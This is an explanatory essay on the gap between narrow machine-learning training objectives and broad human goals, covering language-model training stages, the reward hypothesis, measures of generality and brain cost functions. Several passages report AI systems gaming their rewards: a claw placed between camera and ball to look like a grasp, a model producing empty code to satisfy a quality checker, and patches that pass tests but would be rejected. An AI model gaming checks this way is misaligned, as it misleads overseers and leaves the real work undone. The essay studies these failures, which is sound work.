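# Narrow training objectives and general human goals: the gap between them and its effect on AI progress

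## What a training objective is, and the claim that it is narrower than a human goal

Developers of machine-learning systems usually choose a quantity that a computer can calculate instead of spelling out the behaviour they want. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system in many small steps to raise or lower that quantity, which is called the training objective (older texts also call it the "cost function"). People were claiming at least a decade ago that training objectives are narrower than the goals people pursue, and that this difference affects both what trained systems do and which abilities they acquire.

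For example, to train a model to repair bugs, a developer gives it a code repository and a description of a fault, lets it edit the files, and then runs tests that the model has not seen. The usual reward, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *CodeLift* as a standard recipe for software agents, is 1 if the patch (the proposed change to the code) passes every test and 0 if it fails even one. A few of the tests check the repair itself, and most check that the software still does what it did before. An engineer working on the same bug also wants those tests to pass, but she has other goals that the reward does not measure. She wants the product to work for customers whose situation no test covers, to last through next year's changes, and to make sense to the colleague who will maintain it.

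METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They were strict, approving only 68 per cent of the human patches that METR included, all of which the projects had accepted years before. After correcting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Poor style was one reason, but some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed some functional faults as well as problems with maintainability.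 METR cautions that the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, that they had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The study also concerns the scoring of finished models, and it bears on training only because developers use the same kind of check as a reward.

Even so, developers have reasons to keep using tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) ranks running the code as the most faithful reward available for software repair. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes an experiment in which a model rewarded only for code quality produced empty code or nothing but comments, since a quality checker would find no faults in either.

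### Loss, reward and gradient descent

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and it needs a numerical grade of the output to determine which way to change them. Training either lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the output is, or raises a reward, which measures how good it is. Flipping the sign turns one into the other, so the term "training objective" covers both.

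The most common loss for language models is cross-entropy. A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. Suppose the training text runs "the kettle began to" and the next token is "whistle". If the model gave "whistle" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The loss rises steeply as the probability nears zero, reaching 4.61 at a probability of 0.01. "Boil" would have continued the sentence just as well, but the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "whistle".

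Gradient descent uses this number to adjust the weights. For each weight, it calculates how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and the procedure moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Before the model produces probabilities, it gives each candidate token a raw score. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score equals that token's probability minus one. In the kettle example, this is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so raising the score by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.075. Calculus then converts this slope into slopes for the weights that produced the score. Once the probability reaches 0.5, the slope with respect to the score is −0.5, and it keeps shrinking as the prediction improves, which makes the adjustments smaller.

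Reinforcement learning trains a model on a reward instead of comparing its output with a correct token. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a checker scores each one. The procedure then makes the tokens of attempts that scored better than the others more probable, and the tokens of those that scored worse less probable. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, the credit for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. Suppose a patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. If two out of eight patches pass, each successful patch receives 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failed one receives 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if some of the patches were nearly correct.

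### The stages of training a language model

In 2026, developers train a language model on several objectives in sequence. The model starts with random weights, and the first stage, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token by minimizing the cross-entropy loss above, summed over every token of an enormous body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, expresses the same objective as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes as having "knowledge without behavior". A base model can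 continue almost any text but does little when given an instruction.

Many developers then add a middle stage called mid-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as training on selected, high-quality data to extend the model to new subject areas and longer documents. The objective generally remains next-token prediction.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The developer collects pairs of requests and good answers, and the loss is still cross-entropy, but it is computed only over the tokens of the answer. The model now imitates examples that somebody chose rather than whatever people published. Those examples can also come from another model, as in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the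 outputs of a stronger one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that imitation is limited because qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to copy. The next objective is therefore based on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to raise its score from the reward model. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the previous version of the model. Direct preference optimisation, which needs fewer resources, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers keep renewing the comparisons and reward models in production, although textbook diagrams show only one pass through these steps.

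Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer in mathematics or a test suite in programming. The bug-repairing model is trained this way, as are the "reasoning" models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.5 system card that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. This objective works only on what the model can already sometimes do. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source". As the arithmetic above shows, the model gets no credit when all eight attempts fail.

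The order of training stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents each stage of a model's development, describes pretraining, mid-training, an extension to long documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. The public knows less about the largest commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that after pretraining, the model underwent post-training and fine-tuning to make it an assistant whose behaviour accords with the values in Claude's constitution, a published document. It also reports that the company engages crowd workers to choose between answers, among other tasks. That describes what the company wants, which is a separate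 matter from the losses and rewards used to achieve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that people outside the companies have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed.

A finished language model is therefore the result of several training objectives, each applied to the model that the previous one produced.

### Training objective, intended goal and learned goal

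Anthropic's sentence about its constitution shows why it helps to distinguish the training objective, the intended goal and the learned goal. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. The intended goal is what the people who train or use the system want from it, whether or not anyone can write it down. The learned goal is what the trained system tends to bring about. For the bug-repairing model, the training objective is a reward for a patch that passes all the hidden tests, and the intended goal is good software. The learned goal could match either of these, or be something else that correlated with reward during training, such as making the smallest edit that removes the error message.

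*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives two examples of how the intended goal, the training objective and what the system learns can differ. In the first, researchers wanted a simulated claw to grab a ball, and human supervisors rewarded it when it appeared to succeed. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. The training objective differed from the intended goal because it scored the appearance of a grasp. In the second, a system was rewarded for collecting keys and using them to open boxes, in a setting with more boxes than keys. When the experimenters moved it to a setting with more keys than boxes, it still gathered keys competently, though it had no use for most of them. Nothing was wrong with the reward, but the system had learned to collect every key,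 a habit that had earned reward in training but did not suit the new setting.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. Ngo and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether a network also contains an internal representation of an outcome that it steers towards.

It is easy to assume that a system trained to raise a reward must be trying to raise that reward. The standard textbook of reinforcement learning describes agents in just these terms. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name the belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and state it exactly: the trained model is one of the functions that minimise the loss, out of all possible functions, over the full range of situations it will meet in use. They then divide the distance between the trained model and that ideal into three errors, none of which can be negative:

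excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every function, and may be unable to represent the ideal one. The estimation error arises because training uses a finite and often lopsided sample of the situations that really occur. The optimisation error arises because training ends before it finds the best weights available, either because computing time runs out or because developers deliberately stop early. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, and in practice none of them is.

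This refutation is sound but rather easy. The assumption is so strict that a model that barely misses the ideal violates it just as a useless model does, and the equation doesn't measure how large the errors are in any given system. The argument's force comes from the estimation error. Approximation and optimisation errors leave a model short of its objective, whereas a biased sample, as Maier and colleagues observe, changes the objective itself. They cite an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs and failed when the insects appeared against unusual backgrounds, because it had learned to rely partly on foliage. On the training photographs, a detector of insects and a detector of insects on leaves would have scored almost the same. As with the keys and boxes, many more functions fit a finite sample than fit the world, and the loss does not distinguish between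 those that fit the sample equally well.

A system can depart from what people want because its training objective differs from the intended goal, or because the goal it learns differs from the training objective. The claim that training objectives are narrow concerns the first difference. A better objective would reduce that difference, but the system could still learn the wrong goal.

### Where the claim comes from

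The claim predates today's language models, and early statements of it concerned the AI of their time. In a January 2016 interview, transcribed in Muehlhauser's *Sutskever on Talking Machines* (2016), Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, said that people still specified by hand the cost functions of systems that act in the world, such as game-playing programs and robots. He expected future robots to learn their cost functions from demonstrations, videos or written text, and he expected the results to be complicated and hard to understand. He worried more that people would lose sight of what these complicated objectives contained than that objectives would stay simple.

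Later that year Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student in San Diego, made the most direct case about progress in *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch*, published by KDnuggets. AI had just beaten a leading professional at the board game Go and had reached human level in transcribing speech. Lipton observed that the successes had come where "objectives are easily and uncontroversially quantified", while personal assistants, conversation and medical decisions had advanced little. He asked what single number a doctor maximises, given that patients differ in how they would trade a limb against years of life, and what number a person in conversation maximises. Engagement would be a bad measure, since trolling might be the best way to get it. He added that researchers had been able to settle which method was better by using agreed scores, such as test accuracy or a chess rating, and that they would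 lose this ability with vaguer aims.

*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) is Jeff Kaufman's summary, in his own words, of a talk with Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. In this account, intelligence involves predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having and carrying out complex goals. Research had concentrated on prediction and action, which made sense while many problems had goals as simple as winning at Go. The difficulty of specifying other goals mainly limited where the technology could be applied for now, but it could become dangerous if prediction and action got far enough ahead of work on goals. Amodei's group was already working on the remedy that Sutskever had foreseen. It trained a model to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer and used the predictions as the reward. The example of the claw that hid the ball comes from the same line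 of work.

Time has been unkind to part of this. Conversation was one of Lipton's examples of a stalled problem, and by 2026 most experts agreed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that AI systems converse fluently in many languages. The report adds that in certain simulated settings their diagnostic accuracy can exceed that of physicians, though they lack the reliability that real clinics require. Nobody had worked out in the meantime what number a good conversation maximises. Developers trained models to predict text, which is as easily quantified an objective as any, and then adjusted them with examples and judged preferences. Whatever remains of the claim has to account for that success. In its current form, it runs in three steps:

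1. Training objectives are narrower than human goals. Training requires a loss or reward that a computer can calculate many times over, while people pursue aims that are broad, slow to show results, open to revision and seldom written down.
2. This narrowness limits what training yields. Systems behave in ways that nobody intended where the objective and the intended goal differ, and abilities that the objective does not score go untrained.
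3. The narrowness therefore affects how far progress spreads. An advance in an area with an easily scored objective, such as mathematics, need not bring an advance in areas that lack one.

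## What "narrow" and "general" mean for an objective

An objective can be narrow in one respect and wide in another, so a comparison of training objectives with human goals has to say which respect it means. Five matter most:

1. How many aspects of the outcome affect the score. A test suite scores whether software works and ignores whether a colleague can read it.
2. The range of situations in which the objective applies.
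3. The time that passes before the score arrives. A score that arrives within seconds leaves out everything that happens afterwards.
4. Whether anyone can revise the objective while pursuing it. People often find out what they want by trying to get it.
5. Who sets the objective.

The question of who sets an objective fits the scale from narrow to general less neatly than the others, since one person can set a very broad goal and a committee can settle on a single number. It is on the list because objectives tend to omit the concerns of people who had no say in them.

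| Objective | Aspects scored | Situations covered | Time until the score | Open to revision | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | The result only | Positions in one game | The end of the game | No | The rules of chess |
| Next-token prediction | The probability given to the token that came next | Almost anything people write about | None | No | The developer picks the text, and its writers supply the answers |
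| A checked proof of a stated theorem | Whether every step is valid | One theorem | The time it takes to finish and check the proof | No | Whoever states the theorem |
| A user's thumbs-up | Whatever the user notices, reduced to yes or no | Anything a user asks for | Seconds or minutes | Only as the user's standards shift | Each user |
| "Run this company well" | Profit, customers, staff, legality, reputation and more | Many that nobody listed in advance | Years | Constantly | Owners, directors, staff, customers and lawmakers, who often disagree |

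Chess is the standard example of a narrow objective, but its score comes only at the end of the game. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as zero until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A sacrifice on move 15 may therefore earn no reward until the game ends on move 60.

Proving a stated theorem is a narrow objective mainly because it scores only validity. A checker accepts any valid proof, whether ugly or illuminating. A mathematician who finds halfway through that a neighbouring theorem is more interesting can switch to it, but a system rewarded for proving the stated theorem gains nothing by switching. Rewarding proofs of any submitted theorem would extend the objective to much of mathematics, but it would still score only validity.

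The thumbs-up is harder to classify as narrow or general. It applies to any conversation, and the user can respond to accuracy, tone or anything else she notices. But it compresses all of that into one bit, and she usually clicks before she has acted on the answer. Her rating stays positive even if she follows confident advice about her pension and loses money a year later.

The company is the only objective in the table that is wide in every column, and the only one that no computer can calculate. Training objectives can already match it fairly well in the range of situations they cover. They fall short mostly because they score fewer aspects, score them sooner, and nobody can revise them along the way.

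### A simple formula can make wide demands

Next-token prediction has about the simplest formula of any objective in the table, the negative logarithm of one probability. The abilities needed to lower this loss depend on the text. Suppose a training document contains "417 + 286 =" and the next token is "703". A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 900 three-digit numbers has a loss of ln 900, or about 6.8. A model that can add can bring the loss close to zero. Elsewhere in the training data, the next token might belong to a move in a recorded chess game, the last line of a proof, the dose in a doctor's letter or the reply to an insult. Knowledge of chess, algebra, pharmacology or human behavior lowers the loss in each case, without any added term in the formula.

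The objective rewards a wide range of skills, but some of them only slightly. If one token in a million depends on a particular skill, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 6.8, the average loss falls by only 0.0000068. Skills that leave no trace in writing don't lower it at all. The objective is clearly not narrow in the way that chess is, though whether training on it produces general ability is a separate question.

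Silver and colleagues make a similar argument about rewards. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that acts only to minimise hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to choose where to store them, memory to find them again and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. Its reward is a single quantity, but it needs a variety of abilities because its surroundings are difficult. They add that the choice of reward may matter little, since a squirrel that minimised pain or maximised its survival time would need much the same abilities.

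"Reward is enough" argues that a narrow reward need not limit what a system learns, provided its environment is rich enough. Its main evidence comes from the board game Go. Researchers had split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to fit the pieces together. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and it learned all of these abilities and how to use them together. The same method then produced different abilities in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

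That is good evidence that one reward can produce many abilities within a game. Extending this from Go to the natural world is a conjecture, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes an agent that maximises reward well, perhaps with methods that nobody has discovered yet. The conjecture is also about abilities, and leaves open whether the agent does what anyone wants. Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot that learns to encourage young children to make less mess because it maximises cleanliness, but the children's parents might object to how it does this.

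### A measure of generality across objectives

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave generality a mathematical form. They wanted a number for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that chooses actions. Each environment comes with its own goal, because the environment issues the rewards. The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

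- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
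- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The limit of 1 on total reward lets each environment determine the balance between early and late rewards. The usual approach is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per step, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that any such horizon is too short for some task.

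The weights favour agents that do fairly well in many simple environments over specialists. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of 1/1,048,576. An agent that earns a tenth of the reward in only the 10-bit environment therefore scores about a hundred times as much as a specialist that earns the full reward in only the 20-bit environment. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

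Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it: the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the weights determine which kinds of generality count. An environment containing a company, its customers and its competitors would probably need a very long description, so success there would add almost nothing to the total.

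Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that approximations can approach the true value, but no finite calculation is sure to reach it. Legg and Hutter consider this acceptable in a definition, as opposed to a practical test.

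Υ adds up how well one agent does on many separate objectives. It contains no goal of its own, so it isn't the general objective that narrow training objectives lack. One environment in the sum rewards winning at chess, another rewards alternating between "up" and "down", and for an environment that rewards a certain action there is another that rewards avoiding it. A developer could train a system on a random sample of these environments, which would cover an enormous range of situations, but the score in each would still reflect only what that environment rewarded. An agent with a very high Υ would be good at pursuing almost any goal, but Υ doesn't specify which goal it ought to pursue.

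Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) likewise compared AI systems by the range of tasks they could handle when they applied the definition in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They judged every AI system of the time less intelligent than a human because each worked only in a narrow domain, but they saw a trend towards generality, noting that driving a car is a more general task than chess.

### The reward hypothesis and its critics

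Legg and Hutter express every goal as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the claim that every goal can be expressed this way is called the reward hypothesis. As Richard Sutton puts it, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, distinguish this claim about which goals a reward can represent from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities that come from pursuing any one of those goals.

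One number may not be able to capture a goal with several parts. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Silver and colleagues would combine such aims in a weighted sum. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises.

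For example, suppose that one way of driving the taxi scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If safety has weight w and punctuality has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced option never wins, even though an owner who couldn't accept a zero on either count would choose it.

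This is a problem for weighted sums in particular, since taking the smaller of the two scores also yields a single number but ranks the balanced option higher. Vamplew and colleagues give a stronger example: lexicographic orderings, in which safety always comes first and punctuality only breaks ties. If safety varies along a continuous scale, no single number can represent that ranking. They propose making the reward a list with one entry for each aim. A system that learns about each entry separately could also adapt quickly when priorities change, which would make its objective easier to revise. They concede that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and knowledge acquisition.

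Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found a different kind of limit. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. They studied Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state and action (and sometimes on the state that follows) but never on anything earlier. They proved that some tasks have no such reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is simply Bob's position. Alice is happy with always left, always right, always up or always down, and no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.)

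A smaller task from the same paper makes the reason easier to see. Bob faces two states, with actions A and B available in each, and Alice wants him to choose A in one state and B in the other, whichever way round. Suppose that he passes through both states whatever he does. Write r₁(A) for the reward for choosing A in the first state, and so on. Then:

[r₁(A) + r₂(B)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(A)] = [r₁(A) + r₂(A)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(B)]

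The left side adds up the totals for the two policies that Alice accepts, and the right side does the same for the two that she doesn't. The two sums are equal, so if both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, both unacceptable ones must earn it too, since neither can exceed it. On the grid too, whether a move is acceptable depends on what Bob does elsewhere, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

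The difficulty disappears if the state includes Bob's previous move, because a reward of 1 for repeating that move then expresses what Alice wants. The proof therefore limits what a reward can express under a particular description of the state, and a designer can often change that description. Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. But random tasks don't much resemble the ones people care about, so the result is weak evidence of how often a real designer would face this problem.

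They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which of these environments a system will operate in may therefore have no reward that is safe to choose.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

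- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: her preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if she ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
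- Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories can weaken her preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience, and cannot change it in any other way.

Alice's task with the two states violates temporal indifference. Putting safety absolutely before punctuality violates continuity, and someone who has no view on how to compare justice with mercy violates completeness. A list of rewards can express more goals than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable policies of the kind Alice specified, there is a list of rewards that picks it out. Bowling and colleagues reply that the additional goals violate at least one of the conditions.

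How much that matters depends on whether reasonable goals always meet the conditions, and some don't. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity. A company that maximises profit subject to a limit on its average emissions has a goal of this form, and it would be odd to call that goal irrational. The conditions also describe settled preferences, whereas people who run companies revise theirs as they go.

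### A reward can exist without anyone being able to write it down

Even when a goal meets all five conditions, the proof that a reward exists may not help a developer much. Bowling and colleagues construct the reward from a complete set of preferences over every possible history. Abel and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of a finite environment and a specification of the task, such as a list of every acceptable policy. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 4^100 possible policies, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A developer could easily list the four that satisfy "always move in the same direction", but nobody could compile the list for "run this company well".

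A reward can also exist but be too demanding to compute. If a goal meets every condition except temporal indifference, the reward at each step is the increase in the value of the whole history. For the company, Tuesday's reward would be the value of everything that had happened by Tuesday evening minus the value of everything that had happened by Monday evening. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to calculate such a reward, because it requires a complete memory of the past.

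People can sometimes supply a reward by judging results, even when they could not write down a rule for it. Silver and colleagues suggest using human feedback, such as a thumbs-up, for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. This works well when people can judge the result directly, as with a joke or a photograph. But a thumbs-up for a business plan records only their opinion of the plan, and learning how the business turned out would take years and considerable expense.

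Lipton's question about what number a doctor maximises is therefore compatible with the reward hypothesis. A suitable number might well exist, but a developer needs one that somebody can specify or at least recognise, and proving that it exists doesn't show how to do either.

### The objection that nothing is truly general

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and the Mila institute, doubts that "general" intelligence is a useful idea. On the podcast *The Inside View*, he began his argument with the no free lunch theorem, which he explained as meaning that no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all tasks. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot exist if it means a system that is good at literally anything.

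Richards acknowledged that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about. He accepted that a system could be as general as a human, and perhaps somewhat more general. But he expected that designers would have to decide where a system "places its bets", and that no single system would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit.

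In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. The no free lunch theorem is irrelevant under that definition, though Byrnes acknowledges that Richards's argument didn't depend entirely on it.

Their real disagreement is about what a general system would do with an unfamiliar task. Byrnes thinks Richards pictures a trained model that either can or cannot fold proteins. In his view, if a system as general as a competent human were asked to fold proteins and didn't know how, it would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. If AlphaFold didn't exist, the system would read the literature and try to invent it. Byrnes therefore rewrites Richards's list as building a system for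 folding proteins, building a system for managing traffic, and so on. He grants that folding proteins and directing traffic seem to have no skills in common, but argues that working out what kind of system would solve each problem, and then building it, takes much the same skills.

Byrnes's main illustration is a thought experiment about the young John von Neumann, a mathematician of exceptional range. Could von Neumann build a leading protein-folding system if he had the relevant literature, a computing cluster and 30 years? Byrnes answers "I dunno! But maybe!", and says much the same of a robot traffic guard and a materials factory. Richards had raised the possibility of a society of specialists that calls on different members for different tasks, and wondered whether it should be called AGI, and Byrnes says it absolutely should.

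Both sides accept that machines could match human generality, so they disagree less about whether general systems can exist than their argument over the word "general" suggests. Byrnes has the stronger argument about the definition, because an ability can be useful across a vast range of tasks without covering every conceivable one. Objectives can be general in the same way, as next-token prediction leaves out plenty but is still far more general than winning at chess. Byrnes's argument is weaker on whether the skill of building solutions is shared across fields. The von Neumann example makes that plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular training objective would produce such a skill.

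Byrnes also distinguishes how general a learner is from what its objective is. He notes that AlphaZero learns chess with one reward, and that with a different reward it would become superhumanly good at suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. He expects future developers to be able to give a general system whatever loss functions they like, but he thinks there is no existing theory they could use to choose loss functions that would make the system try to do what they want.

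## The objectives humans work under

The genes that build a human brain contain no description of a fair trial, a mortgage or a scientific reputation, yet people come to care about all of these. The brain may learn under much broader objectives than machines do, or its objectives may also be narrow and the breadth of human goals may come from what people learn under them. If people learn under objectives as narrow as those of machines, narrow objectives are a weak explanation for the machines' limits.

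### Many cost functions, switched on at different ages

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks the brain learns under many objectives, each quite specific. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that machine-learning researchers like loss functions with a simple formula, such as cross-entropy. He suspects that evolution produced many complicated loss functions for different brain areas, and that they switch on at different stages of development, so that each area follows something like a curriculum.

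He had made much the same proposal nine years earlier. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, that these differ between areas and change with age, and that learning takes place within pre-existing structures. By optimising, they meant that the brain can work out how much each neuron contributed to a result and adjust it accordingly, as gradient descent does with weights, and that evolution has shaped which results count as good. They specified this because one can describe almost any process as optimising something, including the motion of a ball. One area might learn to reduce errors in the body's movements while another learns to reduce surprise at what the eyes take in. A visual area might learn simple contrasts in early infancy and faces a bit later because its cost function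 has changed.

Marblestone and colleagues argue mainly that a single general objective would require too much data. A learner that looks for strong regularities may miss the ones the animal needs. Indigo buntings, for example, memorise the constellations before they leave the nest and steer by them when they migrate. The night sky is a small part of a nestling's experience, so a general pattern-finder could easily miss it. An inherited cost function can direct the bird's learning to the stars, and Marblestone and colleagues point out that specifying a cost function may take far less genetic information than specifying the finished skill. Patel added that this would help explain how a small genome can produce a capable brain, since a reward function written as computer code might need only one line.

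In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published a computer model to show how an infant might learn about hands without anyone labelling them. The model starts with a simple detector for moments when one thing sets another in motion. Hands do this constantly, so whatever the detector picks out is probably a hand, and a second learner uses those moments as examples of what hands look like. The model also has a crude face detector, which needs only two dark dots above a line. Because people tend to look at what hands are doing, the model can learn to judge the direction of someone's gaze by assuming that faces point towards hands.

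A crude detector can train a better one because the second learner relies on different cues, such as the shape of the hand and its position at the end of an arm, and so recognises hands that are lying still. Each set of cues then corrects the others, and the combined detector outperforms the heuristics that trained it. Marblestone and colleagues call signals of this kind "bootstrap cost functions". They offered the whole scheme as a sketch and acknowledged that it was far from established which brain processes come from optimising a cost function and which come from innate wiring or other kinds of self-organisation.

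### How a crude signal attaches to an idea

An innate detector can find a hand by its typical look and way of moving, but professional disgrace has no typical look or movement to detect. A month before Marblestone's interview, Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone thinks Byrnes, whose defence of general intelligence appeared in the previous section, has one.

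Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, produces little useful output at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less over a lifetime. It runs the innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem its rewards and other training signals.

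The difficulty is in connecting them. Some group of neurons in an adult's cortex represents spiders, but which neurons do so depends on how that person's learning went, so no gene could wire them to a fear response in advance. The steering subsystem therefore has to rely on senses of its own. One is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual area in the midbrain that reacts to movement, faces and threats. Marblestone took Patel through an example in which an insect reflex comes to respond to words:

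1. Something small and dark skitters towards a woman's skin. Her superior colliculus detects it and a fixed circuit makes her flinch. The concept of a spider plays no part in this.
2. The flinch also produces a negative reward, so she learns to avoid whatever led up to it. That lesson covers only situations much like the original one.
3. A predictor in her learning subsystem receives a copy of the flinch signal and learns to anticipate it. It can draw on her whole model of the world, including objects, places and words.
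4. Inputs that are active shortly before she flinches gain influence over the predictor, and irrelevant inputs lose it. The neurons that represent spiders turn out to be useful.
5. Someone says "there's a spider on your back". The same neurons become active, the predictor signals a coming flinch, and she recoils although she has seen nothing move.

Nobody had to train her on that sentence. The innate circuit supplied a narrow signal, and the generality came from the concepts the predictor used as inputs.

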